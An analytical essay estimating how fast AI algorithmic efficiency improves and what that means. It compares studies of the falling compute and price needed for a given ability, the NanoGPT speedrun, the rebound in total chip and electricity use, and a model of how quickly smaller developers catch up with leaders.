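Because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later estimate uses the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead. To build it, Ho and colleagues gave each model *m* an ability *C_m*, and each test *b* a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*, and assumed that

score = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model scores 73% if its ability is half a unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is half a unit below. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can be compared only through other models that share tests with both.

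Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and left out models with results on three tests or fewer. The equation determines only differences in ability, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an early commonsense test, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a different scale, on which current models score around 160.

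A single ability score omits specialization. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a test of software repairs than their overall ability predicts, and worse on a test that uses images. The weighting of tests is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence. Even so, on tests with more than 25 results, the fitted abilities explained about 71% of the variation in scores on average.

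To get from ability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* is the gain in ability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so only the compute differed. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Among leading models that developers had not distilled from others, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

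The frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so larger training runs would account for the remaining 0.25 or so. At this value of *k*, a gain of that size requires 4.4 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models. Better methods would then account for about half the progress at the frontier, a larger share than in the 2024 study.

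The weak point in this estimate is *k*, which is based on only 12 models. Estimating *k* from one Llama generation at a time gives a yearly gain of fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the twentyfold figure, which comes from Llama 3.1. They also assumed that *k* is constant, although Gundlach's experiments suggest that some inventions work by raising it.

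### Catching up and moving the frontier

Algorithmic efficiency can refer to two rates. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after someone has reached it. Frontier efficiency is how much more a leading developer can get from the same compute because its methods have improved.

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible, can often read about the methods, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% of the training compute, but nobody could have made it before BERT existed. Distillation lowers the compute needed for an existing ability but doesn't create new abilities.

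The highest published estimates are of catch-up efficiency. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. It measures ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common tests, and draws a separate trend line for the compute needed to reach each of a dozen scores. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with the most models was a fall of about 60-fold per year.

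The rate varies widely with the score. The compute needed for an index score of 30 fell about 17-fold a year, while for a score of 45 it fell nearly 30,000-fold a year. The data for 45 cover less than seven months, so converting the fall to a yearly rate magnifies any irregularities. The same calculation gives a fall of almost 100,000-fold a year between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which reflects Grok 4's wasteful training more than progress.

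A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised that objection to Scher's result, which they thought came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. At scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model set the trend, the compute needed fell 17- to 26-fold a year. The commenter withdrew the claim but pointed out that the two models had still moved the average a good deal, and preferred the median.

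Other biases are harder to remove. Developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them for these particular tests, and more test questions have leaked into the training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. In Scher's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. But it cost more to run through the tests, because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

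Scher and the commenter disagreed much less than the headline number suggests. Scher expected the compute needed for a given ability to fall about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter's forecast of the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2 a year after its release implies a fall of about 13-fold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It models each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, as a function of its training compute, release period and developer. Between the first period and the last, improvements in methods shared across the field cut the training compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.4-fold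 a year.

The compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell faster. Among ten major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or six- to sevenfold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. By contrast, compute explained 77% of the best model's score in the first period and 88% in the last, when the best model, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

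The largest of these figures is the least reliable. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute from a model's own parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used for any larger model that supplied its training data. Efficiency also varies widely even after adjusting for developer and date, with models near the top of the range using compute 41 times more effectively than those near the bottom.

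### Better data

Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute does not explain, because most of them come from data. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on expert-written text, training tasks and filtering, and would presumably stop if it didn't help.

The podcaster Dwarkesh and a co-author, J. Han, tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's recipe and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 pair was OLMo-2's recipe, from the Allen Institute for AI, and a dataset filtered with a program trained to predict which text improves a model. They compared the models on ten fairly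 easy tests.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newer recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Some of the gains therefore overlapped, as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

The result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so unhelpful text does it more harm. Large models can absorb lower-quality text, and heavy filtering may leave too little text to train them. Dwarkesh and Han also think recipe improvements matter most for making large runs possible, since many of these improvements keep training from failing as models grow. Their experiment does not capture that benefit or include new sources of data, such as text written by other models.

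### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, fixes the goal and the hardware, which removes most of the guesswork from measuring this decline. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible, using one server with eight H100 chips. The starting point in 2024 was programmer Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes to train.

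*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early NanoGPT speedrun records and the change behind each. A better learning rate and a newer way of marking each token's position brought the time to 31.4 minutes. Muon, a new rule for turning errors into parameter updates, brought it to 24.9 minutes, and changes to the model's design then cut it to 8.2 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had reached about three minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. A team of Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026 (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026).

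The time fell from 45 minutes to 81 seconds in two years, a 33-fold gain, or nearly sixfold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach argues for a much lower rate because the 2024 program reproduced a model from 2019, so contestants could begin by adding improvements that other developers already used. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, a gain of about 30-fold is 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues' paper implies for runs of around 10^18 FLOP.

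Gundlach also used the contest to check whether counting operations is a fair way to measure progress. A program can run faster by doing less arithmetic or by using the chips more fully. Nearly all the speedup came from doing less arithmetic, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. However, the 2024 starting program already used its chips efficiently, so there may have been more to gain from better chip use in earlier years.

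Speedrun contestants tune their programs for one target at one size, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Some ideas do transfer, such as Muon, which Moonshot used to train its Kimi K2 model (*Aster*, 2026). The contest also misses some gains, because its rules fix the data, which may be the largest source of gains, and because inventions that help more at larger scales show little of their value in such a small contest.

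AI systems had set four of the recent records by April 2026, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the update rule and its settings. They made about 10,000 runs on some 14,000 GPU-hours, and the better agent cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. A 2% gain from that much compute suggests that this version of the contest has few easy improvements left.

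Karpathy's later project, nanochat, also uses better training data. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of chip time, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost sixfold, better learning methods fivefold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold, and better data eightfold. Excluding cheaper hardware, these gains multiply to about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

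### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What stayed fixed | Period | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Not given |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Average on ten easy tests, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
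| Gundlach, speedrun | Loss and data, very small models | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | Not given |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, nanochat | GPT-2's test scores, measured in dollars without hardware gains | 2019–2026 | About 1.9-fold | Not given |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | About 3.4-fold | Not given |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest models from major developers | MMLU-Pro score of 15% | 2023–2025 | 6- to 7-fold | Not given |
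| Ho and colleagues | ECI ability, frontier models | To 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Ability, counting all training | Early 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catch-up | Average on ten tests | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (Scher's forecast) |

The low figures mostly come from controlled experiments on small models, which miss improvements that work only at scale. Studies of pretraining loss find gains of two- to threefold a year but leave out reinforcement learning. Another Epoch AI estimate treats the first reasoning models as equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute on some tests, or about 3.2-fold a year over two years. Multiplying that by the 2.8-fold pretraining rate gives about ninefold a year, close to Ho's best guess. Part of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

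The rate also depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, estimates from earlier generations still fit later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. Developers have used a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so a rate measured there probably overstates progress elsewhere.

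*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed for a given ability. The two ends of the range answer different questions. For how soon another developer could match an existing model with little compute, 10- to 20-fold a year is a reasonable guess, but the uncertainty is wide and test scores overstate how closely the follower has matched the original. For how much more a leading developer gets from the same chips, two- to sixfold a year has better support. The price of using a model of fixed ability falls at a different rate, although *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the part due to better algorithms at about threefold a year. Almost all these estimates use models released before 2026, and METR has since found that Anthropic is developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier,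 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

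## Falling prices and rising total use

Better methods also make models cheaper to use. A question that cost 30 cents to answer in early 2025 can now cost a small fraction of a cent, yet the industry keeps adding chips and using more electricity.

### The price of a fixed test score

*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a whole test, rather than the price per token, because newer models often write more tokens per answer. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The tests are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

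For each test, the paper fits the equation

log(cost of the test) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(score/(1 − score)) + *β*₂ × time.

The second term adjusts for each model's score, so *β*₂ measures how the cost of reaching the same score changes over time. If that cost falls fivefold a year, *β*₂ is −ln 5, or about −1.6. The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both cost and score, since few buyers would choose it.

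The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that fit has only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes a small price rise. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* attributes the difference to its allowance for longer answers, later period and larger sample of models.

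Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because providers accept thinner profit margins, or because models need fewer operations to do the same work. To separate these causes, the paper looks at open-weight models alone. Any company can serve such a model, so providers cannot charge much more than their costs, and most of the fall in price should be technical. The faster fall among all models then gives the effect of competition, and dividing the open-weight rate by the yearly gain from cheaper chips leaves the part due to algorithms:

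| Test | Total fall per year | Thinner margins | Cheaper chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.15-fold | 1.43-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.43-fold | 3.3-fold |

The estimate of about threefold a year for algorithms is therefore a remainder, like most of the estimates for training, and its confidence intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. The chip factor is also debatable, because the paper assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI found that operations per dollar rise by 30%. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise the algorithmic part to about 3.5-fold.

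Other evidence in the paper suggests a rate below threefold a year. It cites an experiment in which better models raised energy efficiency 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, not just the best offers, the price falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from cheaper chips. Threefold a year is a fair estimate for a buyer who always switches to the best offer, but too high for the typical model.

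A newer price series shows a faster fall. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about a 725-fold drop. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

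The price of a given ability falls more slowly as the ability ages. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score drops by 66% a quarter when the score is new, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors match it. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the provider's own costs fall more slowly than its prices.

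Training for the tests may also inflate these rates. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that prices fell more slowly on tests with randomized elements. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much the companies' losses had subsidized the low prices, and another expected the cost of finished work, including retries and human checking, to fall much more slowly. Neither objection refutes the trend, but both are reasons to expect smaller savings in practice than 13-fold a year.

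### Why the best results can cost more

*The Price of Progress* found that while the price of reaching any given score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models are larger and reason for longer before they answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

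The paper also estimates how much of the progress came with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer rose about 3.7-fold a year among the models with the best combinations of cost and score, but only about twofold among models that cost the same to run. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for roughly half of the progress. Spending mattered less on the other tests, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made models better at mathematics and software work without making each answer more expensive.

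Agents give users another way to spend more. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures what the extra spending achieves. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents different limits on total tokens and recorded which tasks they solved under each limit.

Tests with small token budgets understated what agents could do. In AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On two public tests of software and command-line work, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's harder exercises, agents attack a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with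 a budget of under 30 million tokens.

Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The pattern holds even when counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so waste doesn't fully explain it. So far AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software, where agents can check their own work. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

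Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of human work to about 14 hours. Better models use fewer tokens on some tasks, but they also make it worthwhile to attempt tasks that people would not have given an earlier model.

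Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, while the most ambitious use of a model grows from one million tokens to 30 million:

| Task | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, old model | 1 million | $10 | $10 |
| Same task, new model | 1 million | $1 | $1 |
| Longer task, new model | 30 million | $1 | $30 |

A customer who repeats the old task now pays $1 instead of $10, and one who moves to the longer task pays $30. If a share *s* of tasks moves to the longer version, the average cost per task is 1 + 29*s* dollars. Total spending returns to its old level when that average reaches $10, at *s* = 9/29, or about 31% of tasks. Customers then use ten times as many tokens. If compute per token fell only threefold, because thinner margins and cheaper chips account for the rest of the price cut, the provider needs more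 than three times as much compute to earn the same revenue.

### When cheaper use raises total use

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would make engines worth using in more places. Economists call the extra use a rebound. It can cancel part of the saving or, if large enough, leave total use higher than before.

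The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of a unit of AI work falls by a factor *g*, and customers respond by buying *g*^*ε* times as much, total spending changes by a factor of

*g*^(*ε* − 1).

When prices fall, spending rises only if *ε* is greater than 1, meaning that use grows by a larger factor than price falls. If *ε* is 0.5, customers respond to a tenfold price cut by buying 3.2 times as much work and spending about two-thirds less. If *ε* is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much and spend 3.2 times as much.

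The same condition applies to compute and electricity if the amount needed per unit of work falls as fast as the price. If it falls more slowly, total use can rise even when demand responds less than proportionally. For example, if the price falls tenfold and compute per unit falls threefold, an elasticity of 0.5 raises demand about 3.2-fold and total compute about 5%. Prices have probably fallen faster than compute per unit since 2024, partly because competition has cut margins, so total compute could grow without a very strong response from customers.

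### Chips and electricity in 2025 and 2026

Total compute has grown while prices fell, which is consistent with the rebound argument. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The total computing power of all AI chips sold to date, measured by their peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch AI's index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of cached history and about 1,000 new tokens. For this work,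 the size and speed of a chip's memory matter as much as its arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak computing power.

The index overstates the capacity agents can use. In a check with Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, a GB300 reached about half the estimated throughput. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold.

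Electricity use has grown too, but the published totals are rougher. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At 10 gigawatts, a full year of use would total about 88 terawatt-hours. In July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the demand in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. Epoch AI bases such estimates on chip sales and each chip's rated power, so they show how much electricity the chips could draw. Actual use is lower when chips are idle.

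The growth rate of power demand is easier to estimate from the chips. Total computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year, and operations per joule on leading chips have been improving by about 40% a year. If the whole stock of chips improved at that pace, its power demand rose by a factor of about 2.6/1.4, or 1.9. OpenAI grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while more efficient chips helped its computing power grow about fourfold a year.

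A strong rebound would produce these trends, but so could other causes. Companies order chips and build data centers well before they know how much customers will use them, so capacity partly reflects their expectations. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment on that scale depends on forecasts and financing as well as current prices. Growth in new chip capacity also slowed sharply after 2023, even though Roodman and Bye found that prices fell rapidly throughout, which would be odd if falling prices were the main cause.

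Models also became more capable as they became cheaper, and the added capability alone may have led people to use them more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agent tokens a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. A sudden fall in price is unlikely to explain the increase, since researchers do not pay for their own tokens and lower list prices would have reduced the dollar value of the same amount of use. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which gave researchers a good reason to use them more regardless of price.

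Supply can also limit use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that if current trends continue, agents may soon need more compute than the world's chips can provide. Frontier models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. In such a shortage, total compute depends on how many chips manufacturers can make, so it is a poor measure of how customers respond to price.

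The totals are not enough to determine whether elasticity is above or below 1, as a rough calculation shows. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed piece of work threefold a year, the world's chips, with 2.6 to 4.6 times the capacity, could do about 8 to 14 times as much of that work as a year earlier. Meanwhile its price fell 5- to 13-fold. If the chips were fully occupied with such work and the lower price caused all of the increase, the elasticity would be between 0.8 (ln 8/ln 13) and 1.6 (ln 14/ln 5). Any growth that came from better models or speculative investment would lower the true figure.

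A price cut on an otherwise unchanged model would give better evidence, because any change in use would then be a response to price. Developers of closed models rarely make such cuts. *The Price of Progress* found only one closed model in its data whose price changed after release, so most price cuts come with a new model that also has different abilities.

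## Who gains when training becomes cheaper: a simple model

Cheaper training lets small developers build models that only large companies could afford before, while large companies can use the same savings to build stronger ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of both effects. The paper adapts this model from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which is about AI systems that need less training data.

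### From dollars to performance

A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations *b* the money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines what performance *p* those operations produce:

*b* = *f_h*(*i*) and *p* = *f_a*(*b*), so *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

The *h* stands for hardware and the *a* for algorithms. Better chips raise the first function and better methods raise the second, so the same spending gives higher performance over time. Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as loss. Abilities such as solving coding problems are harder to predict because they can appear abruptly as performance rises.

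When training becomes more efficient, a given performance costs less to reach (the *access effect*) and a given budget buys higher performance (the *performance effect*). Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. In 2021, a student with $5 could therefore match the 2017 result, and a laboratory with $1,000 could beat it.

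Suppose a new ability requires a $300 million training run, and this cost falls threefold a year. A company that always spends $100 million per training run gets the ability after one year. A company that spends $10 million gets it after about three years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after a little over nine. By the time the $10 million company gets the ability, the $100 million company is already training models that would have cost $3 billion at the start. In this model, every developer eventually gets the ability, but their order stays the same.

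### How long a follower takes to catch up

Pilz and colleagues do not calculate how long a follower has to wait. The formula below extends their model and is not part of their paper. Suppose the leader trains a model with *B* operations, and the follower has only *B*/*R*. If the compute needed to match that model falls *a*-fold a year, it is *B*/*a*^*t* after *t* years. The follower can afford it once *a*^*t* = *R*, which gives

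*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *a*.

| Leader's compute advantage (*R*) | Lag at 3-fold a year | Lag at 16-fold a year | Lag at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

A hundredfold advantage lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of *R*. A tenfold gap between large and small developers is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

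The result depends heavily on *a*. Threefold a year is close to the measured rate for pretraining, where improvements mostly help everyone. If nothing else changes, the follower matches the leader's old model after 2.1 years, but the leader is still ten times ahead in effective compute.

The rates of 16-fold and 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also include gains from copying and distillation, which mainly help followers. Suppose the leader's budget is ten times the follower's, the compute a follower needs to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, and the leader's own methods improve threefold a year. The follower then stays 0.8 years behind, and the leader's effective compute grows about 2.5-fold in that time. Copying would therefore reduce the tenfold gap in budgets to a gap of about 2.5-fold in effective compute.

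The formula also assumes that catching up is equally hard throughout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that keeps working in secret while the leader pauses. In this model, most of the follower's early progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. Later the follower depends on its own research, and a shortage of compute slows it most at this stage.

### When budgets grow

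If the follower's compute also grows *g*-fold a year, the lag becomes ln *R* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *g*). Even if the follower's spending stays flat, its compute grows about 1.3-fold a year because chips get cheaper. At *R* = 10 and *a* = 3, this shortens the lag from 2.1 years to 1.7. If both developers' compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total did in the year to mid-2026, the lag would be 1.1 years.

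If the leader's compute grows faster, the follower can match the old model just as soon, but the next model becomes harder to match. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, about the recent rate for the largest models, while the follower's grows 2.6-fold. After three years the compute gap has widened from tenfold to 71-fold, and the lag is back to 2.1 years. The lag keeps growing by almost four months a year.

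Leaders have raised their spending quickly. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Such growth can continue only while revenue or investors support it. If leaders' spending stops growing while smaller developers' spending continues to grow, the lag shrinks.

Leaders also use compute to find better methods. Under Ryan Greenblatt's equation for software progress, which Tadepalli uses, a developer with ten times the research compute and the same staff improves its methods 2.8 times as fast. If neither developer learned from the other, the gap in effective compute would widen even if their budgets stayed constant. The size of the final training run is therefore a poor measure of the leader's advantage.

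### Shared and secret methods

The basic model assumes that every developer gets every improvement. In practice, OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader has a secret method that triples its efficiency, a tenfold gap becomes thirtyfold. At a catch-up rate of threefold a year, the follower's lag grows from 2.1 years to 3.1.

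Companies' secret methods seem to explain only a small part of the lead at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues broke down the rise in the best MMLU-Pro score between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was 2.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Company-specific methods mattered much more among smaller models. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and the analysis leaves out reasoning models.

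Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* also argues that AI companies have few important secrets. Its evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data.

Copying takes time even when the method is public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI points out that a copier also has to finish a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader makes further progress. Large developers can also copy small ones, particularly when the small ones publish their models.

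Distillation is different because it transfers ability mostly from strong models to weaker ones. Epoch AI's author guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation transfers less ability to smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Leaders could also keep their best models private, leaving followers less to learn from.

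Some methods help large developers more even when everyone knows them, because they save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. If most future gains follow this pattern, small developers will get less from published research than the basic model predicts.

This pattern could partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up at the time. Developers that remain short of compute might find methods that work better in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

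### A ceiling on useful performance

Leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves them very little. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, efficiency gains let everyone else catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models will converge for a similar reason. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips, at 1.4-fold a year, and better methods, at 2.8-fold. Their formula for the loss is

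loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is effective compute in FLOP and 1.7 is the part of text that no model can predict. By this formula, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader spends over $300 million against the follower's $1,000, but the difference has shrunk to about 0.09. An older scaling rule puts the peak much later, after about ten years.

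A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers' scores always converge in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. If the measure has no limit, scores converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few useful measures grow that slowly.

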